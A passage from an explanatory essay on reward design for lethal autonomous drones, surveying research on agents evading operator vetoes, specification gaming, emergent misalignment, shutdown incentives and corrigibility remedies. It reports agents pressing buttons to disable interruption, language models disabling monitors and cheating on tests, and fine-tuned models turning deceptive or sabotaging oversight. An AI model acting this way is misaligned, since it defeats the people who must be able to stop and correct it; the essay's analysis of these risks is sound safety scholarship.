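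Even a large penalty covers only the actions that the designers thought of. Suppose they subtract 500 points for attacking the operator and 500 for attacking the communications tower. A drone that loses the signal by flying behind a ridge still ends with 96 points, after a deduction of 4 for fuel. The designers could penalise flying behind ridges, but aircraft also do that to hide from missiles. To remove the incentive with penalties alone, they would have to penalise every way of cutting off the operator by more than v × n × k, including those that are useful for other reasons.

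Giving no reward for a vetoed kill does not solve the problem either. A drone then gains nothing by striking after a refusal, but if it breaks the communication link before the operator can answer, it receives no refusals and earns the full reward for all ten kills.

### When the score misses its purpose

In the veto example, the agent receives reward for strikes that the commander does not want. Researchers have documented several ways this mismatch between reward and purpose arises.

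Goodhart's law is usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dharna and colleagues illustrate it with NetHack, a dungeon game whose real goal is to bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon to the surface. Agents succeed too rarely to learn from success alone, so researchers train them on the game's score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold and descend. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. A drone scored by kills could similarly learn to attack easy targets while the one that mattered escaped.

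An agent can also exploit the letter of its objective, which is known as specification gaming. In simulated StarCraft II battles, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some units could regrow their shields, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and shoot them down again instead of destroying the units, so the shaping reward led them to prolong the fight. Colijn and Podar imagine a deadlier case in which a system that measures enemy presence by the sound of gunfire begins to attack building sites and fireworks.

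A system can also game a specification when it is not receiving a training reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking during training from a finished model exploiting flaws in the task it is given. If weapons software takes its goal in words, a loosely written order could have the same effect as a badly written reward.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. The agent learns a goal that earned full reward in training but differs from the intended one, and the difference shows only when conditions change. Clark cites the best-known demonstration, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a platform game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin.

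Training for obedience could fail in the same way. If the simulated operator refuses strikes only near towns, the agent might learn to avoid towns rather than to heed refusals, because both earn the same reward. It would pass every test that used the same pattern, but might ignore an operator who refused a strike in open desert.

### What has to be true of the agent

Clark discusses an objection to the general theory from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that instrumental incentives are weaker than their supporters claim and that an agent with randomly chosen desires is no more likely than not to promote its own survival. This objection has little force against the drone example, because the drone's goal was not chosen at random and the 30 points can be calculated from the reward.

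A more serious objection comes from Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), which argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space that people defined for it. A chess program chooses among chess moves, so it cannot decide to stop someone from unplugging it, however much computing power it has. That is correct for a chess program, but the boundary is harder to find for agents in complicated simulators. After the StarCraft researchers closed the shield loophole, their agents found a way to break the simulator. An agent's real search space is everything the code allows, which may be more than its designers intended.

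An agent trained by trial and error can learn to resist vetoes only if it has at least one action that affects the operator or the link, meets vetoes during training, and finds that the action leads to more reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small environment that meets these conditions. An agent walks across a grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. On the way it must cross a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the run ends. Pressing a button disables the interruption but makes the walk longer.

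The researchers trained two standard algorithms there for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow, as earlier theory had predicted, did not. A2C learns from the results of its own behaviour, including interruptions, so it assigns the direct path a lower value. Rainbow estimates what the best actions would earn if it could carry them out, so it ignores the interruptions. To get this result, the team had to change the code so that Rainbow learned from the action that took place, not the one it had proposed.

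With the same reward and off switch, one algorithm produced an agent that resisted the switch and the other produced an agent that was indifferent to it. An incentive in the reward function does not by itself determine what an agent will learn, but designers of combat agents cannot assume that they will get the harmless result. Liu and colleagues built their air-combat system on MAPPO, which belongs to the same broad family as A2C.

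The published air-combat simulators do not meet these conditions because they have no operator and no radio link to break, so a policy trained in one cannot have learned to evade a veto. It might still lose contact with its operator in a real aircraft, for example by diving behind a hill to escape a missile, but that would be an accident. Clark notes that Alex Turner, who proved some of the main theorems on power-seeking, argues that trained policies do not optimise reward, so the finished policy need not compare 70 with 100.

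Against this, Clark cites Krakovna and Kramár, who argued in 2023 that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown even in situations it has never encountered. Their mathematical argument assumes that the agent has acquired a goal from training and pursues it competently. That assumption is reasonable for a planning system but doubtful for a small network that turns sensor readings into stick movements.

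There appears to be no public case of a military agent removing, evading or deceiving its operator to collect more reward. This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, since armed forces publish little about their tests and few known systems have had the opportunity to do it.

Language models are the main exception to the need for experience, because they already contain a great deal of information about operators, orders and radio links. Clark gave eight leading models the premises of his argument and asked what followed. Six of them concluded, in most of their attempts, that the agent has a reason to make human intervention less likely or less effective. Clark notes that this is not evidence of any deployed system's goals. Other researchers have found that language-model agents sometimes put a task above their overseers' decision to stop them.

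Good behaviour in such tests can also mislead. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to language models without explaining the rules. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored very well on accepting interruption, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose. Training smaller models on the visible reward in these environments widened the gap between that reward and the hidden measure of safety.

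### Narrow training that spreads

A kill reward might also change an agent's conduct outside combat. Researchers have found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which further training on insecure code led OpenAI's GPT-4o to recommend violence as a way to make quick money and to call for the eradication of humanity. Later teams produced the same effect by training models on bad advice and by rewarding them for exploiting loopholes in harmless tasks.

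Domingues and colleagues measured how much the effect varies. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B 0.079. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, at 0.001, perhaps because the training method reached only part of its unusual network. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. The team trained each combination only once.

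Deception was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. This is especially worrying in a weapon, because an operator often has to rely on the system's own account of a target. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a case closer to kill scoring, in which models that learned to exploit the reward on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned.

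The effect is also fairly easy to reduce. *Persona Features* found that 200 examples of good behaviour fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early avoids much of the damage. For GPT-4o, training more gently removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the task. In a hypothetical example, the paper warns that a defence ministry might train a model to refuse fewer requests and get one that deceives its users and sabotages systems.

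No published study appears to have tested whether training on lethal rewards spreads in this way. The closest military work, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), examined which targets existing language models choose, but not how training on kills would affect those models. They sometimes suggested strikes that international humanitarian law forbids, and the choice of model predicted legal and moral risk better than anything else the study measured.

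The gap matters little for a small flight-control network, which only flies and shoots and so has no other behaviour to corrupt, but it matters much more for a language model that proposes targets, reports on them and answers a commander's questions. A first experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could train an open model on simulated targeting decisions scored by kills, train a second copy on the same decisions scored by whether it followed the operator's instructions, and compare the two using the benchmark published by Domingues and colleagues.

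## The case that a lethal objective can be specified safely

Engineers who think a lethal objective can be made safe mostly accept the arithmetic of the veto problem. In the ten-target mission, the drone scores 70 by obeying three refusals and 95 by leaving radio range. But leaving raises its score only because its designers rewarded every kill and left the operator out of the score, and they can change both.

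They also point out that the reward is only one part of a weapon. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, hold an armed robot to roughly the same requirements as a human unit. Commanders must be able to predict what it will do, qualified people must hold authority over the outcome, and investigators must be able to trace any failure to a person. A system trained on a crude score could still meet these requirements if a reliable safeguard controlled when it could fire.

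Researchers have proposed changes to the reward, the training algorithm and the systems around the trained policy. Most of these proposals come from general AI safety research, which has tested them on toy problems or analysed them only in theory.

### Paying only for authorised kills

The simplest change is to reward a kill only if the operator has explicitly approved it. Like a block on firing without approval, this means the drone gains nothing by cutting the radio link, but it can still gain reward by getting the operator to approve the three refused sites.

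Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show how strong this kind of incentive can be with a robot that works at a concert venue. The robot is meant to give wristbands at the door to guests old enough to drink, and it later works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. People check 1 per cent of the guests and deduct a point for each wristband decision the robot got wrong. A robot that judges guests by how old they look earns about 0.5 points per guest, while one that gives everyone a wristband earns 0.99. With the same penalty, people would have to check more than three guests in four before giving everyone a wristband stopped being the higher-scoring policy.

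The operator's approval has the same role for the drone as the wristband, and the drone supplies much of the evidence the operator uses to decide. It could send the camera frame that leaves out the school, or submit its doubtful sites when the operator already has 20 requests waiting. Nobody would have to program this, because training would reinforce whatever kind of report won approvals.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, among other solutions, basing the reward on random checks that the agent can neither influence nor predict. In the drone's case, an analyst with separate sensors might examine one strike in 100. A kill that the analyst judges proper earns 10 points, an improper one loses 10, and unexamined kills earn nothing. Misleading the operator about a doubtful site then lowers the drone's expected score, however rare the checks are, because only examined strikes count.

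The drawback is a much weaker training signal. Kill rewards are already sparse, and this scheme would make them a hundred times rarer. Designers could avoid this problem by training in a simulator, where they could easily check every strike, but the simulator would have to include schools, decoys and an operator who can be misled. The published air-combat simulators include none of these, so there is no evidence yet of how a combat agent would behave under such a reward.

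### Compensating the agent for a refusal

Designers could also reward the drone for accepting a refusal, so that it gains nothing by preventing one. If a refusal earns the same 10 points as a kill, an obedient drone seems to get the full 100. But if the drone loses 1 point for the munition used in each strike, a kill is worth 9 points and a refusal 10. Seven kills and three refusals then earn 93 points, while ten refusals earn 100, so training will favour whatever provokes refusals.

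Soares and colleagues proved that rewarding an agent for shutting down on command can fail if the reward is too small or too large. If it is too small, the agent has an incentive to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, even if doing so somewhat reduces its reward. If it is too large, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed, and it might do something harmful to alarm its programmers into pressing it. To avoid both incentives, the reward has to equal what the agent would otherwise have received.

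In the example, that means giving 9 points for a refusal, but a fixed 9 points fails when the sites differ. If the drone has an 80 per cent chance of hitting a distant site, the expected reward for the strike is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, which is 2 points less than for a refusal. The drone would gain by raising doubts about its hardest targets and withholding doubts about the easy ones.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tested an agent in a small grid world. The agent earned reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received a correction that switched it to picking only ripe fruit. When Hudson gave the agent a large reward for accepting corrections, it often ignored a ripe fruit next to it and went after supervised fruit to get corrected.

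Armstrong and O'Rourke give a formula for the exact payment:

C = V(old) − V(new)

V(old) is the most reward the agent could expect from that moment if nobody had intervened, and V(new) is the reward it expects under its new instructions. For the distant site, if the refusal changes nothing else, C is 7. The estimates must be the agent's own, even if they are wrong, because its incentive depends on what it expects. If the designers used their own more accurate estimates, C would no longer match the difference the agent expects.

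*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found that a compensating reward calculated after the agent reaches the point where people can stop it may not remove the incentive to avoid that point. Even a perfect compensating reward only makes the agent indifferent to refusals. If the drone loses the signal behind a hill, and climbing to regain it would lower its score by 1 point for fuel, an indifferent drone has no reason to climb.

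Some philosophers are less worried about agents that seek to be stopped. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building systems whose goal is to be shut down, partly because a system that escaped human control would switch itself off and do no further harm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, since encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. With a weapon, the risk depends largely on how the agent provokes the refusal. A drone that collects refusals by aiming at schools will kill people if one refusal arrives late, whereas one that reports every school it sees wastes its operator's time.

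Hudson's own method does not reward the agent for being refused. It gives the agent the option of ignoring corrections without penalty, predicts what each course of action would earn if the agent ignored them, and gives that amount as reward as soon as the agent chooses. It adds a small bonus for accepting corrections and sets the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate reward counts. In the ten-target mission, staying in radio range would earn 100 if the drone ignored every refusal, and leaving would earn 95. With a bonus of 1, staying and obeying earns 101, staying and ignoring refusals earns 100, and leaving earns at most 96. Since the reward is the same whether or not a refusal comes, the drone gains nothing by provoking one either.

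Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds, one based on the interruption environment in which the A2C algorithm had learned to press the button that disabled its off switch. Agents trained with the method usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in the other ways Hudson tried almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. Models that knew how to disable the monitor did so 73 per cent of the time when their stated goal was simply to pass the tests, and 1 per cent of the time when the prompt described the transformed goal.

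The models still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases under the transformed goal. An agent that accepts correction may need it often, and Hudson acknowledges that serious damage can happen before anyone asks for a correction. The method also needs an accurate prediction of the reward the agent would get by disobeying. To learn that, a simulated drone would have to practise ignoring orders early in its training, which an armed force might reasonably object to.

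### Keeping interruptions out of training

Another group of methods leaves the reward alone and changes what the agent learns from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person meant only to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions changed the task it was learning.

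Whether this happens depends on the algorithm, as the gridworld tests of A2C and Rainbow showed. Orseau and Armstrong proved that interruptions do not bias what Q-learning, the method behind Rainbow, eventually learns, but do bias Sarsa, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including those a person forces on it. They also showed how to correct Sarsa by having it learn from the action the agent's own policy would have chosen.

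In the drone example, an agent trained this way would value the mission as if nobody ever refused a strike. Staying in range would be worth 100 and leaving would be worth 95, so it would stay. The operator's refusal rate would not affect the calculation, so refusals would give the agent no reason to avoid the operator.

The drone would also learn nothing from the refusals, so it would propose the site next to the school on every mission and the operator would have to refuse it every time. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written a correct reward function and that interruptions are an outside disturbance. But when an operator refuses a strike to protect civilians, it is usually a sign that the reward function is wrong.

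The proofs assume a finite number of situations and an agent that keeps trying every action in all of them, so interruptions cannot be certain from the start of training. Combat simulators have too many situations for an agent to try every action in each. The approach could still suit some combat agents. SAC, one of the algorithms that learned to hit a simulated aircraft with a single missile, estimates future reward in much the same way as the corrected version of Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the approach would work for methods that adjust the policy directly, such as MAPPO, which Liu and colleagues used to train their air-combat teams.

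In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) used PPO, the algorithm on which MAPPO is based, to train a simulated, unarmed drone to reach a destination among ten other aircraft. A supervisor sometimes took over the steering, and the policy updates gave the drone no direct credit or blame for the steps the supervisor flew.

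The steps just before a takeover still get credit or blame for what follows, so an agent whose manoeuvres made takeovers less likely could learn to avoid them. The takeovers in training came at random times, so the drone could not prevent them, and the experiment cannot show whether it would have tried.

Conrad and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the drone gets control back. The drone relied on a memory of earlier observations because its sensors often failed, and after a takeover that memory no longer matched the situation. The team flew each mission twice, with and without a takeover. With an ordinary design, the drone collided after the takeover but not in the uninterrupted flight in 15 per cent of the pairs. Three designs that told the drone when someone else had been steering cut this to between 4 and 6 per cent. Wiping the memory when the drone resumed control made collisions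 more common.

A combat drone could have the same problem if an operator steers it away from a refused site and then releases it. It would choose its next target using a distorted memory of where everyone was, so it might accept every refusal and still be dangerous in the minute after one.

### Uncertainty about the objective

A drone might also defer to its operator because the operator knows something that it does not. Suppose that a strike is worth +10 with probability 0.7, when the site is a valid target, and −40 with probability 0.3, when it stands next to a school. The drone has three options:

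- Firing without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5.
- Holding fire is worth 0.
- Asking an operator who always answers correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The drone does best by asking and has no reason to disable the link, because the operator's refusals block strikes that would reduce its reward. A drone certain that every kill is worth 10 would get 10 for firing and 7 for asking, so it has no reason to defer. The two drones differ only in how certain they are about the value of a kill. *The Off-Switch Game* proves the general result that, if the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the agent is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad.

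Real operators make mistakes, and the argument weakens as they make more. Suppose a bad strike is worth −10 instead of −40, which makes firing without asking worth 4. If the operator gives the wrong answer in a share e of cases, asking is worth 7 − 10e, so the drone does better by firing without asking once e passes 0.3. If a bad strike is worth −40, holding fire is best once the operator is wrong more than about 37 per cent of the time. A drone that estimates bad strikes to be very harmful therefore fails safely when its operator is unreliable, but one that estimates them to be less harmful may fire without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* compares the problem to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

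The drone's uncertainty can also disappear. If it can fly closer and look for the school, it might cut the probability of a bad strike to 0.01. Firing is then worth 9.5 and asking an operator who errs one time in 20 is worth about 9.4, so the drone no longer has a reason to ask. Soares and colleagues made a related objection before the off-switch game appeared. They imagined a system that is unsure what satisfies people but certain that its goal is to satisfy them. It would study which drugs work best and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

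The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and found that the best policy may then be to act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new operating system, and only the user knows which system the computer runs. The pair's expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, but 1.75 if it asks about the new code and runs the old code without asking, because the old code does little damage on the wrong system.

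A drone and its operator are in this position, since the drone sees the site and the operator knows about the ceasefire. Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always defer if it can send the human everything it has observed. Sending only some of its observations does not always help, and can lead the machine to defer less. A drone with a narrow or jammed radio link can send only part of what it sees.

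Designers also have to choose how uncertain to make the drone about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that a machine that is too certain has less reason to let a fallible person stop it, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. An ordinary kill reward makes the drone overconfident because it gives every kill a fixed value. Designers could approximate the right uncertainty by hiding schools from the drone in a simulator, heavily penalising strikes near them, and telling a simulated operator where they are. The drone would then learn that asking the operator earns more reward. This experiment would be fairly cheap, but the published work on air combat does not include it.

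### Limits outside the reward

All of these proposals still work through the agent's incentives. The remaining option is to take some actions out of the trade altogether. Let c be 1 on any step when the drone breaks a rule, such as firing without approval, and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of λ, training solves this problem:

maximise E[(r₁ + r₂ + …) − λ(c₁ + c₂ + …)]

Constrained reinforcement learning solves a different one:

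maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

E is the average over many runs, and d is the number of violations the designers will tolerate per run. The penalty of 50 for removing the operator failed once the mission grew to 17 targets, but with d set to 0, no number of targets can justify removing the operator. Many training algorithms enforce the limit by adjusting λ automatically, raising it while the agent breaks the rule too often. λ would settle above 51 with 17 targets and above 300 with 100 targets, so engineers would not have to guess either figure.

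A constraint would suit the boundary rule in Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator, where discounting can make the reward for two kills outweigh the penalty for leaving the permitted area. Leaving would then count against a limit that kills could not raise.

The limit applies to an average, though. If d is 0.1, the drone may cut off its operator in one mission out of ten, and the policy with the highest reward will do so in the missions with the most refusals, where it gains most. Setting d to 0 avoids this in theory, but a neural network learns to respect a limit only approximately, and nothing enforces the limit once training ends. The designers still have to define a violation, and deliberately losing the signal behind a ridge is much harder to detect than firing without approval.

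A theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports keeping safety separate from the score. It shows that, across a broad class of problems, no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility. These problems include an action that lets the agent permanently replace its own reward with a higher one. A drone has no such action if engineers fixed its policy before the mission, so the theorem matters more for systems that keep learning in the field.

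Ron Arkin proposed putting the limits on lethal force in a separate component between the software that proposes a strike and the weapon. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It holds a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and allows a strike only if the strike breaks none of them and the mission's orders require it. It then looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians. Arkin's team demonstrated the design in simulation.

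*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, still uses one of Arkin's test cases. A drone that may attack enemy convoys inside marked zones finds one with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. To judge this strike, a governor has to recognise the buildings and estimate who is inside, and it is disputed whether legal rules can work as such constraints at all. The rule for the veto is much simpler, because checking whether the operator has said yes requires no understanding of the battlefield.

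A governor also affects training. If it is active in the simulator, blocked strikes earn no reward, so the agent will learn to propose strikes that get through. Some of these will be better strikes, and others may approach from an angle that hides the hospital from the governor's sensors. If engineers add the governor only after training, the agent cannot have learned to get around it, but it also has no experience of being blocked and may behave erratically after a block, as Conrad and colleagues' drone did after a takeover. Governor sensors that the agent's manoeuvres cannot affect would help with the first problem, and training with random blocks would help with the second.

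Brutzman and colleagues go further and keep learned rewards out of mission control. They object that reward-based control may rank a mission goal above ethical behaviour. Instead, they write a mission as a chart of goals, each of which can end in success, in failure or in a warning that the vehicle is about to break a rule. Software can then prove before launch that no path through the chart breaks a listed rule, and a rule can require the vehicle to consult a commander before it uses lethal force. The team developed this approach over two decades, including sea trials of unmanned submarines. Their proof covers the plan but not the vehicle's perception, since they assume that the vehicle can tell when it is about to break a rule.

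Arkin, Wagner and colleagues are trying to measure how far a system deserves such trust. With DARPA funding, they are developing readiness scores based on many simulated variants of a mission. A score of 0 means the proposed use would be illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher scores mean it exceeds that minimum. A commander could use the scores to decide where to send a system. The scores would be much less informative if developers also trained systems to raise them.

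The strictest limit requires a person to release the weapon. The drone's software cannot fire without a signal that only the operator's equipment can produce, so it cannot fire after a refusal, whatever its training reward was. The drone can still influence what the operator sees. It also cannot fire where the enemy jams the radio, which gives armed forces a military reason to relax the rule. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike.

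### Training rules on the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme provides the best evidence that a trained combat agent can respect limits in a real aircraft. The forbidden head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials were harmless because they happened in a simulator. The programme's next stage, however, put agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly while pilots on board stand ready to take over.

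In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A for more than 17 hours against simulated opponents. DARPA reported some differences from the simulator but no major problems. In September 2023, the aircraft fought a piloted F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

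DARPA announced the results in April 2024 but did not say which side won. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The agents had to follow the training rules that bind human pilots, including minimum distances between aircraft, and DARPA reported that they did. The safety pilots did not have to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

These flights show that the head-on attacks of 2020 were not an unavoidable result of training agents to win dogfights. They give less evidence of which remedy worked, because the agents' training, the limits in the aircraft's software and the safety pilots all contributed. The rules were also easy to check, since an aircraft can measure its distance from another with its own instruments. The flights did not test a situation in which someone on board refused strikes that would have raised the agent's score.

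In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the AI-controlled X-62A for about an hour. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust the AI with deciding whether to launch weapons. An hour of good manoeuvring is weak evidence for that trust, because the decision to launch depends on what the target is and who is near it, which the flight did not test.

In a later European test, in May and June 2025, the defence companies Saab and Helsing flew Helsing's Centaur agent in a Gripen E fighter with a pilot aboard. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft for long-range engagements and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Designers can reward such an agent for reaching good firing positions without giving it any means of firing, although the pilot's decision may still depend heavily on the agent's signal.

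## The case that optimising weapons for lethality can be right

A weapon that obeys every refusal and limit still exists to kill, so its builders need a moral justification as well as a safety case. Some defenders of such weapons expect machines to break the law of war less often than soldiers do. Others appeal to a commander's duty to spare troops needless danger, or want machines that follow the rules to take over the fighting entirely. Armed forces often describe lethality as their purpose and argue that a more effective weapon can shorten a war. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says that near-future military robots will "inherit their goals from us", and these arguments justify giving them quite different goals.

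### Soldiers as the standard

Ron Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that armed robots could behave better than human soldiers, which he considers a low bar. He does not expect them to behave perfectly.

Arkin's main reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may die if he waits to find out. A robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. Arkin adds that a robot would not feel the anger a soldier may feel after a friend's death. Nor need it share the human habit of forcing new information to fit expectations, which he thinks contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could also combine information from more sensors than a person can, and report abuses by the soldiers beside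 it.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin concludes that if a robot can follow the law of war better than people do, using it saves civilian lives and may even be a duty. He limits the claim to narrow situations in which robots work alongside soldiers, and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* applies the argument to the American airstrike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. A drone with Arkin's governor would have had the hospital's coordinates marked as a no-fire area and would not have fired on its own. But the US military's inquiry found that the aircraft's crew had taken off without the list of protected sites. A drone launched in the same hurry might have lacked the list too, and would then have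 had to recognise the hospital from the air.

### What the Iraq surveys measured

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a survey that a US Army mental health team carried out in Iraq in 2006. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and for the first time asked about ethical conduct. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant that they had damaged Iraqi property, or hit or kicked someone, when it was not necessary. Arkin quotes further results:

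| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

In addition, 17 per cent of the respondents thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

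These figures are disturbing, but they do not describe the average soldier. *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007) reported that officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat. The respondents also judged for themselves what had been "necessary". The numbers are also uncertain. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) counts 44 per cent of the same 1,320 soldiers as willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. That leaves 56 per cent not counted as willing, compared with Arkin's 45 per cent. The two counts may treat unanswered questions differently.

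Many of the answers concern attitudes. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official says that the troops who held such views did not act on them. That is too generous, given that a tenth of the respondents admitted mistreating someone, but their opinions about torture still don't show that they tortured anyone.

Arkin's comparison requires knowing how often soldiers attack people they should not, which the survey does not measure. None of the misconduct that respondents admitted to was an unlawful killing. The setting is also wrong for his purpose, because the survey covers a counterinsurgency, in which fighters live among civilians, while Arkin says his robots are for wars between states and not for the counterinsurgencies of the time.

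Soldiers can also improve. After a second survey in 2007 found similar results, an American division in Iraq gave all its troops 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training. Officers showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and led discussions of what the characters should have done. Warner and colleagues compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who admitted needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 41.6 to 64.4 per cent. Reported hitting and kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

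The team did not assign soldiers to training at random, so something other than the training may explain part of the change. Elsewhere in Iraq, though, longer deployment was associated with worse conduct. If an hour's discussion can more than halve one kind of abuse, it is fairer to compare a robot with a well-trained soldier than with the soldiers of 2006.

Arkin also cites a claim that only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers interviewed about the Second World War had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the chance. The figure came from the army historian S. L. A. Marshall, and historians have long doubted it. If it is right, it counts against the rest of Arkin's case, because soldiers' reluctance to fire had kept many people alive. A robot that fired whenever the rules allowed would remove that reluctance, and so would kill more people lawfully while killing fewer unlawfully.

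### What restraint requires of the reward

A trained robot will disregard self-preservation only if its designers leave self-preservation out of its reward. Cao's air-combat agents lose 200 points when a missile shoots them down, the same number they gain for a kill.

Suppose that a robot sees a figure who is an enemy fighter with probability p and a civilian otherwise. Killing a fighter earns k points and killing a civilian costs W. If the robot waits and the figure is a fighter, he destroys the robot with probability s, which costs it L. Firing is worth pk − (1 − p)W, and waiting is worth −psL, so the robot does better by firing when:

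p > W / (W + k + sL)

With W = 90, k = 10 and no penalty for its own loss, the robot fires only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the target is a fighter. With a penalty of 100 for being destroyed and an even chance of it happening, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. Like a frightened soldier, the robot then accepts more risk to civilians to protect itself, though it feels no fear. Raising the kill reward k to 90, with no penalty for its own loss, lowers the threshold to 50 per cent. If W is zero, because the simulator contains no civilians, the robot fires at anyone who might be a fighter.

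Arkin's argument therefore supports an objective with a heavy penalty for wrongful killing, little or no penalty for losing the robot, and a modest reward for lawful kills. Someone who maximises kills would choose the opposite weights. Arkin builds restraint into the governor rather than a reward, and his robots hold fire under uncertainty. Dakota Digital Academy concedes that other armed forces could make firing the default.

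### Sparing one's own soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, defends drones by arguing that commanders owe protection to the people they send to fight. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) sets out Strawser's "principle of unnecessary risk". A commander who orders someone to achieve a good goal must choose means that do not expose that person to lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The duty holds only if the safer means do not violate justice or make the world worse.

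Strawser then argues that a commander in a just war must use drones, because they protect their pilots without preventing them from acting justly. He sees drones as continuing a "long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014).

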